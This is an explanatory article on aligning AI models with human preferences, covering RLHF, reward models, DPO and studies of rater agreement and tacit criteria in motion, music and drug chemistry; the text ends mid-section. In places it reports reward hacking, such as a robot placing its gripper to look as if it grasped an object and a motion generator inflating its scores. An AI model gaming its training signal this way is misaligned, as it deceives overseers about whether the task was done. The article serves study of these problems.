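# Aligning AI models where people find it hard to state or label what they prefer

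## How models are trained on human judgments

Preference alignment is the stage of training in which developers adjust an AI model so that people like its outputs better. A language model first learns to continue text from a very large collection that contains both good and bad answers. Programs that generate music, animation or molecules also start by imitating existing examples. Imitation doesn't teach a model which outputs are good, and for many tasks nobody has a formula for scoring them, so developers ask people to judge them.

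Raters, the people who judge a model's outputs, may be experts, paid workers or users of a product. A rater usually sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one, a judgment called a comparison. Having raters judge every output a model produces during training would be too expensive, so developers use a limited set of comparisons to build a proxy (anything that stands in for human judgment) and train the model against the proxy. The best-known version of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has worked well for short written answers. Human motion, music, candidate drugs and long programs are harder, because people may be unable to say what they are looking for, or may disagree, tire, or run out of time to check.

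### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. Somebody has to write the rule that turns behaviour into a reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg, where the right rule is far from clear.

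Their team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, replaced the rule with a person's judgments. The person watched two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one closer to the goal, called a tie, or declined to compare them. A neural network fitted to these choices then supplied the reward. As the robot improved, the person compared new clips. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper could do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. In that hour, it had practised for about 70 simulated hours, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the paper.

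The team did write a reward for a backflip by hand, though retellings often say nobody could. According to the same post, they spent two hours on it and produced a short formula that multiplies backward rotation by a weighted sum of terms such as height. It worked, but the flip looked "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from comparisons. The comparisons saved perhaps an hour and captured something about the look of a good flip that the formula had missed.

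Christiano and colleagues rated the backflip themselves, and they knew exactly what they wanted. For more ordinary tasks they used contractors, who got a one- or two-sentence description and typically took three to five seconds per comparison. The simulated robotics tasks had a known reward, which the researchers hid from the program. Training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on that reward directly. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were less consistent. In Qbert, the program never got past the first level when trained on human comparisons, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

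*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) extended the method to written text, and ChatGPT brought it to the public in late 2022. Developers have since used it to train most leading chat models, as well as image generators such as Midjourney. Lambert (2025) recounts this history in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### Collecting the comparisons

InstructGPT, the immediate forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern for training language models on human judgments. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 requests, and the team trained GPT-3, OpenAI's existing language model, to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 requests.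 (A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons, so ranking produces many comparisons with little extra work.) At the end of training, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. Ouyang and colleagues said the model had moved towards the stated preferences of one group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and made no claim about human values in general.

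Raters compare two answers rather than score each out of ten, mainly because Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Raters often also record how much better the preferred answer is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly keep only which answer was preferred. If both answers are wrong, raters choose the less wrong one, and a model can still learn from that choice.

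Teams try to have raters compare outputs from the model being trained or a closely related one, because other models behave differently and make different mistakes. They also collect comparisons in rounds. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, one program learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

Collecting human comparisons is expensive. Lambert's example of a smaller purchase for a language model is a contract of about $500,000, with the comparisons delivered over several weeks. In music, the largest known collection has roughly 300,000 comparisons and belongs to a system called MusicRL, according to *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (Herremans and Roy, 2025). The collection is private, so other groups cannot build on it.

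### Fitting a learned scorer

Developers then use the comparisons to train a scorer, which most of the literature calls a reward model, to judge new outputs without a person present. For text, it is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer at the end, so that it outputs a single number for an answer instead of the next word.

To get from "A beat B" to numbers, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden strength, here the score s, and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise:

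P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose A has a score of 3 and B a score of 2. The difference is 1, so A should win with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself and does not show that the output is good.

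Training the scorer means finding the parameters that make the raters' choices most likely. For each comparison, the training program computes a penalty of −log σ(s_winner − s_loser), where log is the natural logarithm, and adjusts the scorer to reduce the average penalty. The penalty is 0.31 if the scorer puts the winner one point ahead and 1.31 if it puts the winner one point behind. Most of the correction comes from pairs that the scorer ranks differently from the raters, because those pairs have a larger effect on the parameters.

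In the plain formula, the predicted chance that the stronger output wins approaches 100% as the gap in scores widens. But people sometimes press the wrong button, however wide the gap. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted chance at 95%.

### Three ways to use the comparisons

The simplest use of a scorer is best-of-N sampling. The model produces N outputs for one request, say 16, the scorer rates them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The model does not change, and every request takes N times as much computation. In rejection sampling, developers pick the top outputs in the same way, often from 10 to 30 candidates per request, and then train the model to imitate them, which makes the gain permanent.

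Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model step by step, so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. InstructGPT's last stage did this on 31,000 requests for which no human labels were needed, because the scorer did the judging. Left alone, this process would chase the score wherever it led. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model, and the reward for an output y becomes

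s(y) − β log(p(y) / p₀(y))

where p(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to that output and p₀(y) is the probability that the original gave to it. The constant β sets how much drift costs. With β at 0.1, an output that has become ten times as probable as it used to be loses 0.23 points. Averaged over the model's outputs, the logarithm is a standard measure of distance between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, and papers usually call this term the KL penalty.

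*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The scorer is reliable only for outputs like those the raters compared, so the model should stay close to them. Without some restraint, the model may also collapse into a handful of high-scoring answers. The penalty slows over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls, but does not rule it out.

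Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, and it drops the separate scorer. Their starting point is that the penalised objective above has an exact solution. The best possible model gives each output the probability

p*(y) = p₀(y) · e^(s(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that request add up to one. Calculating Z would mean summing over every possible output, which is hopeless in practice. But one can turn the equation round and solve for the score:

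s(y) = β log(p*(y) / p₀(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores. Both outputs in a comparison answer the same request, so they share the same Z, and it cancels:

P(A beats B) = σ( β log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − β log(p(B)/p₀(B)) )

Every term on the right side of the equation can be computed from the model being trained and the original model. Developers can therefore train the model directly, adjusting it until the outputs people preferred are the likely winners of their comparisons, without fitting a separate scorer or generating new outputs. In a sense there is still a scorer, because the change in an output's probability from the original model serves as its score.

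At a β of 0.1, a predicted win rate of 73% requires the winner's probability to grow about 22,000-fold relative to the loser's. Because a text's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, a 5% increase in the probability of each word in a 200-word winner is nearly enough.

DPO is also used outside text. In *Facial Expression Generation Aligned with Human Preference for Natural Dyadic Interaction*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) used it to train a simulated listener that reacts to a speaker's face and words. Raters scored four generated reactions and a real person's recorded reaction, and the best and worst of the five became the training pair.

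Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning on summaries and simple dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert reports that later controlled comparisons slightly favored reinforcement learning. One suspected reason is that DPO normally uses a fixed set of pairs, often written by other models, while reinforcement learning keeps scoring new outputs. Many developers still use DPO because it is much simpler, and Lambert thinks the choice of data matters more than the choice of algorithm.

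### Measuring whether raters agree

All three routes depend on the quality of the comparisons, so it helps to know how often raters agree. Agreement is the share of cases in which two raters, or one rater on two occasions, reach the same verdict. The raw figure overstates raters' consistency because some verdicts match by chance. Two people who chose between paired outputs by tossing coins would agree about half the time.

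Kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most there could be:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If two raters agree on 80% of comparisons and chance would give 50%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.6. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters comparing summaries agreed 72% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.44 if chance is 50%.

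Two raters sorting outputs into acceptable and unacceptable can agree by chance more than 50% of the time. If each calls 90% of outputs acceptable, they would agree on 82% of cases by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an observed agreement of 80% would be slightly worse than chance.

### What the method takes for granted

The pipeline runs on any comparisons, including bad ones, so the result is useful only if raters can tell better from worse. OpenAI acknowledged in 2017 that its method was only as good as the rater's intuition about what looks right. In one example, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture that helped raters judge depth.

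Raters must also be consistent, because the Bradley-Terry model gives each output one fixed strength. But people's preferences shift as they work through a long batch, and the screen layout can sway them. Lambert adds that a preference may have several dimensions, which the scorer has to reduce to a single number.

Raters must roughly agree, or the scorer will learn an average that may suit none of them. Good instructions help but don't ensure agreement. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports significant disagreement even between raters who understood the task in a similar way and were trying to be consistent. For the summaries, the researchers themselves agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and about 80% on the easiest. Agreement reached about 95% where they had discussed the cases, which large-scale labelling rarely allows.

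People also need time to judge what they see. A two-second clip of a robot takes a few seconds to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that, for all but the shortest clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length.

In four areas one or more of these conditions gives way.

**Human motion.** People can see immediately that a walk or a smile is wrong, but often can't say why. Chen and colleagues also warn that raters can confuse how realistic or appealing a face looks with how well its expression fits the conversation.

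A request for "upbeat workout music" could mean retro guitar solos or techno, and Herremans and Roy stress that which piece is better depends on the listener, the culture and the occasion. A piece also takes minutes to play, so a rater comparing two has to remember the first while listening to the second.

A chemist cannot tell from a candidate drug's structure whether it will work or be toxic. Only laboratory and clinical tests can settle that. The chemist can say which candidate seems worth making, but that judgment draws on experience that is hard to put into rules, and a colleague may well choose differently.

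A program of several thousand lines can read well and still fail on an input the rater didn't think to try. Checking it properly may take a skilled programmer hours or days, but a rater with many comparisons to make has only minutes for each.

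## Criteria people use but cannot state

Raters asked what is wrong with an animated walk may say only that it looks unnatural. This repeats their verdict and gives a programmer nothing to turn into a formula. Their criterion is tacit, meaning that they can reliably tell good outputs from bad ones but cannot state a rule that would do the same.

Researchers can test both parts of that definition. Raters are reliable if they judge the same output the same way when they see it again, or if a model fitted to some of their choices predicts the others. They cannot state their rule if the rule they write down predicts their choices clearly worse than the fitted model does.

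A rater who can say little about a choice may instead have no settled preference. A listener who prefers one melody on Monday and the other on Tuesday, for no reason to do with the music or the occasion, has no hidden rule to recover. *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences* (Schilbach, 2020), a lecture for economics students, treats preferences that people cannot inspect separately from preferences that circumstances can change. Other raters cannot judge the thing at all. A chemist who looks at a molecule and guesses whether it is toxic may give the same confident answer every time and be wrong.

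The lens model, a diagram psychologists have had since 1952, shows how a person uses visible cues, such as symptoms, to judge something they cannot see directly, such as whether a patient has a disease. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) uses the model to identify where awareness can fail. A doctor may overlook a cue, or may not know how well it predicts the disease or how much weight they gave it. When criteria are tacit, the person weighs the cues consistently but cannot report the weights. When a preference is unsettled, the weights change from one occasion to the next. When someone is unable to judge, the available cues do not predict what matters, however consistently the person weighs them.

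If a rater gives steady weights to criteria they cannot state, a scorer can recover those weights from enough comparisons. If the rater has no settled preference, extra comparisons only average out their moods. A scorer fitted to someone who cannot judge will copy their mistakes.

### Knowing without being able to tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with cyclists, who keep their balance without being able to say how and may even hold a wrong theory about it. He explains this by saying that people attend to a whole by relying on its parts. Someone who sees that a friend is annoyed attends to the mood, and notices small changes around the eyes and mouth only as signs of it.

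Faces were one of Polanyi's main examples of things people recognise without being able to say how. The British police of the time built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, but a likeness was only one clue among others. Polanyi also mentions the spy Klaus Fuchs, who hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold and recognised him only in a film of him walking.

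Polanyi thought that focusing on the parts of something damages a person's grasp of the whole, at least for a while. A batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. But Polanyi added that taking something apart can deepen a person's understanding of it if they then put it back together.

One objection is that a scientist can film a cyclist, work out how the cyclist balances and write it down. Polanyi replied that people could ride before anyone had done so, and that learning the parts of a skill does not teach anyone to combine them. That seems right, but it leaves open what the cyclist or the rater has in their head. Newell and Shanks discuss experiments in which people learn to sort strings of items that follow an artificial grammar and then cannot state the grammar. These people may compare each new string with strings they remember, or use small partial rules, rather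 than rely on unconscious knowledge of the grammar. If so, asking them to state the grammar is asking about something they never used.

An animator may judge a walk by its resemblance to thousands of remembered walks. A learned scorer can handle this because it can learn those resemblances too. But it is harder to interview the animator and turn the answers into a rubric (a written list of criteria for grading outputs).

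### Reasons that may not be the real ones

Most people give reasons for their choices when asked, but Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that these reasons are often wrong. In one of their studies, 52 passersby in a shop looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair nearly four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked directly.

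Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people do not observe the causes of their choices but infer a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, and are right when it happens to be the real one. If so, a developer who asks raters what makes a melody good and writes a reward from their answers may reward criteria that the raters do not use when they judge melodies.

The main objection is that Nisbett and Wilson never asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in sequence. A shopper who works from left to right, and prefers each pair to the one before as long as it is no worse, will always choose the rightmost of several identical pairs. Newell and Shanks point out that this shopper would be correct to say they were judging quality and to deny that position mattered to them. Nisbett and Wilson did concede that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly, and that they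 had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) adds that their review of earlier research was selective.

Newell and Shanks also cite later experiments in which people explained their own behaviour better than onlookers could, and they see little convincing evidence for unconscious influences on decisions. Sher and Winkielman (2014) replied that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence. They take the claim of unconscious influence to mean only that what drives a judgment can differ from what the person reports. Only this weaker claim matters for training models, because if a rater's written reasons predict their choices poorly, it makes no difference to a developer whether the rater's criterion is unconscious or merely hard to put into words on a form.

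### When giving reasons changes the choice

Asking people for reasons may also change their judgment. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained experts had already ranked. Half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others wrote about something unrelated. Ratings from the students who gave no reasons correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.11 for those who gave reasons.

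In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Both those who analysed their reasons and those who rated every attribute of every course made choices further from expert opinion than the control group did. Wilson and Schooler think this happened because people give too much weight to reasons that are easy to name, such as a jam's chunkiness. Rating many attributes also made the options look more alike.

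Newell and Shanks re-examine the jam study in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from their book *Open Minded*. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their ratings, so they may have done worse because they forgot the tastes rather than because they thought about their reasons. In an early version, five students explained each jam straight after tasting it and came closer to the experts' ratings, though five is far too few to settle the question. The students' ratings also matched the reasons they wrote, so they were aware of some of the basis for their final choice.

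Using experts as the yardstick raises another problem, because a student who comes to like a different jam after reflection has not obviously made a mistake about their own taste. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) granted that an attitude changed by reflection might even be better informed, though they still thought the change could do harm. A team collecting comparisons can safely conclude only that a form requiring a written justification before the choice may collect different choices from one that asks for it afterwards.

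### Nineteen chemists and 4,000 fragments

*Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* (Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues, 2012) tested whether experts know their own criteria. Nineteen chemists at the drug company Novartis went through about 4,000 fragments, small molecules from which chemists build larger, drug-sized ones, and marked those they would be willing to develop. The instructions were deliberately vague. A grid on the screen showed each structure with its number of non-hydrogen atoms and one estimated chemical property.

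The team then fitted two kinds of statistical model to each chemist's choices and tested them on choices held back from the fitting. They grouped dozens of measurements into 14 properties, such as size, polarity and the arrangement of rings, and looked for the smallest set that still predicted well. One kind of model needed 2.1 properties on average and the other 1.6. In a questionnaire afterwards, the chemists reported using an average of 8.1. The properties they named were not systematically related to the ones that predicted their choices. Size was the best predictor of chemist 3's choices by both methods, but chemist 3 had not listed it, even though the number of atoms was on the screen throughout.

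A "property" here can involve a fairly intricate rule. Chemist 1's choices depended mainly on which chemical groups a fragment contained. The chemist generally avoided one type of ring atom but accepted it if the fragment also carried a carboxylic acid. To check that their method could detect rules with more properties, the team ran it on simulated chemists with known criteria, and it recovered as many as four properties.

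Even so, the gap between eight properties and two is probably smaller than it looks, for reasons that have little to do with self-knowledge:

- The team had already filtered the collection for solubility, unwanted chemical groups and other basics. A chemist may care a great deal about a fault that none of the remaining fragments had.
- Many molecular properties rise and fall together. A chemist who looks at several overlapping properties could leave a record that one or two of them predict equally well. Newell and Shanks describe the same problem with doctors who treat excess weight and high blood pressure as interchangeable signs.
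- The questionnaire came after thousands of decisions spread over two months, and it relied on recall.

People are better at recognising their rule than at stating it. In a study that Newell and Shanks recount, doctors made prescribing decisions about 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, they looked at 12 bar charts of weights and picked the three that seemed closest to their own. The chart that best described their actual decisions was among the three 48% of the time, against 25% by chance, so the doctors partly knew their criteria.

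The chemists also only partly met the reliability condition. The survey repeated 227 fragments, and on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the chemists matched their own earlier choices at 0.52 on average and one another's at 0.28. Only 8% of the fragments had agreement from at least three-quarters of the chemists, and most of that agreement was about which fragments to reject. The chemists often relied on the same property but wanted different values of it. For example, chemist 16 liked certain fused ring systems that chemist 10 disliked.

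### Agreement about human motion

Raters judging motion come much closer to the ideal case. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024), by a team from Peking University and Huawei, describes MotionPercept, a dataset of 18,260 questions about computer-generated movement. Each question showed four clips of a figure side by side, each about three seconds long. The same generator had made all four from one request, such as "walk" or "lift dumbbell", using different random noise. Raters usually picked the most natural clip, but for one generator with steadier, less varied output, they picked the worst. They used the other two options, "all good" and "all bad", only 2.3% of the time.

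The ten raters were ordinary adults from an annotation company. All ten independently answered a sample of 312 questions. They were unanimous on 82% of them, and any two raters agreed on about 90%. If two raters picking at random among four clips would agree 25% of the time, kappa is roughly 0.87, about twice the figure for raters comparing written summaries.

If these people were applying a simple rule, an engineer should have been able to write it down. Engineers had tried, and the team tested 12 of the resulting measures on pairs of clips. For each pair, they checked whether the measure gave the better score to the clip the rater had chosen, which would happen half the time by chance.

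The researchers then trained MotionCritic, a scoring model, on 46,740 pairs from MotionPercept using the Bradley-Terry method, and tested it on another 5,823 pairs. The training clips came from a generator called MDM. For a harder test, the researchers used 804 motions from FLAME, a generator built on different data, and had them judged by a person who had not rated the training clips.

| Measure | Matches raters on MDM | Matches rater on FLAME |
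|---|---|---|
| Contact between body and ground | 71.8% | 69.8% |
| Jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| Average distance of the joints from a recorded motion | 62.7% | 58.4% |
| Feet sinking through the floor | 53.6% | 55.6% |
| MotionCritic | 85.1% | 81.4% |

No hand-made measure scored above 72% on either set. But a scorer trained on human ratings can still do poorly. MoBERT, an earlier scorer trained on ratings of 1,400 motions, scored 49.4% on MDM, no better than chance.

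Part of MotionCritic's 85% accuracy probably comes from fitting the preferences of particular raters. When the team split the data so that no rater's choices appeared in both training and testing, the model's accuracy on MDM fell to 80.1%. That was still well above the 68.1% scored by the best hand-made measure on the same split.

The model also worked on recordings of real people, which were not in its training data. The team sorted 1,190 recorded motions into five groups by score and asked five new volunteers to compare motions from different groups. The volunteers' preferences followed the scores, and the lowest group contained faulty recordings. In another collection, many of the lowest-scoring motions showed people interacting with objects, and a good movement can appear to defy gravity when the object isn't shown.

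### Training a motion generator against the scorer

The team then used MotionCritic to fine-tune MDM, a diffusion model that generates a motion by starting from random noise and removing it over 1,000 steps. Each round of fine-tuning began with an ordinary update on recorded motions. MDM then removed most of the noise from a new motion and predicted the finished result directly, and MotionCritic scored that prediction. Because MotionCritic is a neural network that reads joint rotations, the training program could calculate how a small change in MDM would affect the score and adjust MDM accordingly, without the trial and error of reinforcement learning.

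The program also applied a KL penalty, but measured it against the previous round's output instead of the original model's. This penalty could slow the generator's drift, but only the updates on recorded motions pulled the generator back towards the original model. The team also ignored any score above 12, roughly the highest that real recordings received. Without that cap, the generator raised its average score by inflating its scores on a few motions, and the results got worse overall.

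| Fine-tuning rounds | Average MotionCritic score | Requested action recognised | Distance from recorded motions (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.64 | 98% | 0.13 |
| 400 | 2.54 | 98% | 0.11 |
| 600 | 2.78 | 98% | 0.18 |
| 700 | 3.45 | 92% | 0.54 |
| 800 | 2.73 | 88% | 0.50 |

New volunteers compared motions from different stages of the run and rated later ones higher, right up to the end. Jittering, twisting and floating became much rarer. These gains had no visible downside for the first 600 rounds, but after that the share of motions in which a recognition program could identify the requested action fell from 98% to 88%.

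The volunteers could hardly have noticed, because the team hid the request from them, as it had from the original raters. A figure told to drink could have made a smooth, lifelike wave and won its comparison. MotionCritic had learned from people who judged only how natural a movement looked, so it had no reason to protect anything else. (Some later motion rewards also score how well the movement fits the request.)

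FID, in the last column, measures how far a whole set of generated motions lies from a set of recorded ones. The team regards it as a poor guide to human preference, and for most of the run it was. But it rose sharply at the same point that recognition fell, so it may have reflected a real change that the volunteers were not asked about. The team advises using MotionCritic either to train a generator or to evaluate one, but never for both at once.

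### How much of the agreement was taught

Training accounts for some of the raters' near-unanimity. Before they started, the team gave them video examples of six faults to reject, including stuttering, limbs passing through the body, and figures that drift instead of walking. A longer list of failures in the instructions included jitter and sliding feet. Raters had to pass a pilot test. An expert then checked a tenth of every batch, and the whole batch had to be redone if the expert and the rater disagreed on 10% or more of that sample. The team also revised the guidelines during the work in response to these checks. People trained to one standard will agree more than untrained people, but the team did not give an untrained group the same questions, so the size of the difference is unknown.

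Training cannot fully explain why people's preferences agreed with the scores. The agreement held in the later studies, where the volunteers were students who answered a campus announcement and simply picked the better of two motions.

The instructions listed "body pose is unnatural" as a fault, but the rater still had to decide which poses are unnatural. Even the more concrete faults were hard to define. Everyone can understand an instruction to reject feet that sink through the floor, yet the formula for that fault matched the raters' choices barely more often than chance. Raters could name many of the things they were looking for, but nobody had written down how bad each fault had to be to count, or how to weigh a slight stutter against a stiff arm.

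The motion study did not ask raters to explain their choices, so it does not show whether they could state their criteria. The chemists had to explain theirs but were much less consistent. Motion is therefore the clearest case of reliable judgment that engineers have failed to put into a formula, while the direct evidence that experts misdescribe their criteria comes from chemistry. Raters may also have agreed about motion partly because the faults were obvious. As generators stop producing floating figures and twisted limbs, raters will have to judge subtler differences and may agree less.

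### Knowledge to capture or bias to correct

John Coley, a psychologist who worked on the Novartis study, told the magazine Chemistry World that the gap between what the chemists reported and what they did suggested intuition built up over years of experience. On that view, a developer should collect the choices, ignore the explanations and train a scorer to imitate the expert. Novartis chemists later supplied comparisons for such a scorer, MolSkill. Yet Coley and his co-authors put "human bias" in their study's subtitle, and the gap could also be evidence of bias. The stocking shoppers' choices were consistent too, but a scorer trained on them would have learned a useless preference for whatever lay on the right.

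Kutchukian and colleagues found merit in both views. Simple rules can beat elaborate ones when outcomes are hard to predict, because elaborate rules tend to fit chance patterns in past experience. Several different drugs may also work on the same target, so a chemist can reasonably start from a kind of molecule they know how to work with. But one chemist's habits can also lead a whole project in a poor direction, so the team suggested having two or three chemists with different backgrounds choose the starting points.

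Others think people could explain many of these judgments if they were asked better questions. Chris Lipinski, who devised a well-known rule of thumb for drug-like molecules, told Chemistry World that chemists agree much more if they first say whether anything about a molecule worries them and then say whether they could fix it. Newell and Shanks cite a study in which 19 flight instructors described their criteria in structured interviews. For 12 of them, the stated criteria predicted their judgments better than a statistical model of their past decisions did. Where better questions work, a developer can get criteria that other people can read and challenge, which a learned scorer does not provide.

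Imitating people's judgments is a safer aim when their impression is itself the goal than when it stands in for some other outcome. Characters in an animated film need to look natural to viewers, so imitating viewers' judgments is close to the real goal. A walking robot also has to stay upright, but MotionCritic does not simulate the physical forces that determine whether it will. Whether a drug fragment succeeds becomes clear only years later, and Kutchukian and colleagues had no record of which ones did. A scorer fitted to chemist 3's choices would learn to favour large fragments, but those choices could not show whether the preference came from experience of what works or was only a habit.

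## Disagreement between raters and the limit it sets

Developers usually train a scorer on the choices of many raters, who often disagree. This disagreement limits how well any scorer can predict a rater's choice. The reasons for the disagreement determine what the scorer should learn from it.

Suppose two chemists compare the same two molecules, and one picks A while the other picks B. There are at least four possible reasons:

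- One of them slipped. They misread a structure or pressed the wrong button, and would probably choose differently if they saw the pair again.
- They have different tastes. One likes a type of ring that the other avoids, and both would make the same choice next month.
- They had different contexts in mind. Nobody told them what the drug was for, so one imagined a pill and the other an injection. If someone had described the project, they might have agreed.
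- There was nothing to choose between the molecules, but the form made them pick one.

Collecting more votes averages out raters' mistakes, but it doesn't resolve differences in taste. If raters disagree because context is missing, the request should include that context. If two outputs are equally good, a scorer should learn to give them similar scores, but a single vote that forces a rater to pick one trains it to score them differently.

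### Asking the same person twice

Asking a rater the same question twice helps show whether raters disagree because they make mistakes or because their preferences differ. If mistakes were the only cause, raters would contradict their own earlier answers as often as they contradict each other's. Raters whose stable preferences differ contradict themselves less often than they contradict each other.

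*Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds* (Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram, 2004) describes an experiment at the drug company Pharmacia, which was buying compounds for its collection. In 2002, 13 chemists reviewed about 22,000 candidates, split into 11 lists, and rejected any they thought undesirable. Unknown to them, every list also contained the same 250 compounds, all of which a very experienced senior chemist had already rejected. Most of the chemists reviewed two lists and so judged the 250 twice. They were not very consistent in which ones they rejected. This matters to a drug project because rejecting one compound effectively removes similar ones from consideration too.

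Lowe (2015), a medicinal chemist who writes a column for the trade magazine Contract Pharma, recounts a study in which a panel of chemists got the same lists again after some months, and apparently none of them noticed. Each chemist's two sets of picks differed about as much as the picks of two different chemists. That evidence alone would suggest that chemists have no lasting tastes.

Lowe gives neither the study's name nor its figures, but later studies suggest the opposite. In the Novartis fragment survey, chemists agreed with their own earlier choices much more than with one another's. Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, found the same pattern in comparisons. Kappa was about 0.6 for a chemist's repeated answers and 0.32 to 0.40 between chemists. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from lasting differences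 between people.

Flexer, Lallai and Rašl (2021), in *On Evaluation of Inter- and Intra-Rater Agreement in Music Recommendation*, asked people how similar pairs of songs sounded and repeated the test two weeks later. These listeners also agreed with themselves more than with each other, even though they were of similar age and musical background and had heard almost none of the songs before. Their mood affected how well they matched their earlier answers, so a changed answer is not always a mistake. Agreement was lower when all the songs came from one genre, probably because listeners could no longer use genre to judge similarity. Interviews in a pilot for this work, *Can We Increase Inter- and Intra-Rater Agreement in Modeling General Music Similarity?* (2019), had suggested that genre was a major factor.

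Repeat questions have two weaknesses. Raters who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are, so researchers hide the repeats or wait weeks before asking again. Raters also change their answers when two outputs are nearly equal, which can look like carelessness. But careful raters change their answers mainly on these pairs, while careless raters change them on easy pairs too.

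### Taste, context or a tie

Raters with shared tastes should form clusters. If disagreement were only random error, knowing that two raters had agreed on ten questions would not help predict whether they will agree on the next. Kutchukian and colleagues found that some pairs of chemists chose more alike than others. Seven of the 19 chemists chose largely by the arrangement of rings, and two of those, chemists 11 and 19, had an overlap of 0.47 in their selections, compared with an average of 0.28 between chemists. Individual chemists' choices were also fairly predictable, whereas random errors would not be. For 15 of the 19, a standard statistical model scored above 0.7 at separating the fragments the chemist would select from the rest, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

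*What is your true decision metric*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an objection to the fragment survey. The lists contained groups of similar molecules, and everyone would agree that a project should not take all of them. Two chemists with the same taste could therefore pick different members of a group and appear to disagree. This may explain some of the low overlap, but it would not make one chemist favour a ring system that another avoids. The problem does not arise when raters compare two outputs at a time, because they don't have to assemble a varied list.

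Clustering raters by their answers cannot show whether they differ in taste or in the context they imagine. A chemist who has spent twenty years on cancer drugs may imagine a cancer project every time, and will then give consistent answers that look like a personal taste. The direct test is to state the context and ask the raters again. If they disagree less, some of the original disagreement came from imagining different contexts.

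There is little direct evidence from such tests. *On Inter-Rater Agreement in Audio Music Similarity* (Flexer, 2014) describes the closest available, which comes from MIREX, an annual contest for music software. In 2006, agreement among people who judged whether two songs "sound similar" reached a kappa of only 0.21. Agreement among those who judged the similarity of melodies reached 0.37, and an early review of the contest attributed the difference to the vaguer question about songs. But the two groups judged different material, so the wording may account for only part of the gap.

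A tie button can show whether raters see any difference between two outputs. If half of them choose A, half choose B and hardly anyone presses the button, they probably have different tastes. Without the button, weak preferences are hard to tell from strong ones. Choung and colleagues suspect that their chemists often relied on personal experience when neither molecule was clearly better. A chemist who did so might make the same choice every time without caring much about the result.

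People can also disagree about whether two options are tied. In a survey that Flexer cites, users compared pairs of music recommendation systems and could call them equally good, but at most 80% of users did so for any pair.

### The highest accuracy a scorer can reach

Developers often test a scorer by counting how often it gives the higher score to the output a rater preferred. When raters disagree, no scorer can match all of their votes. The highest accuracy a scorer could reach is called the ceiling.

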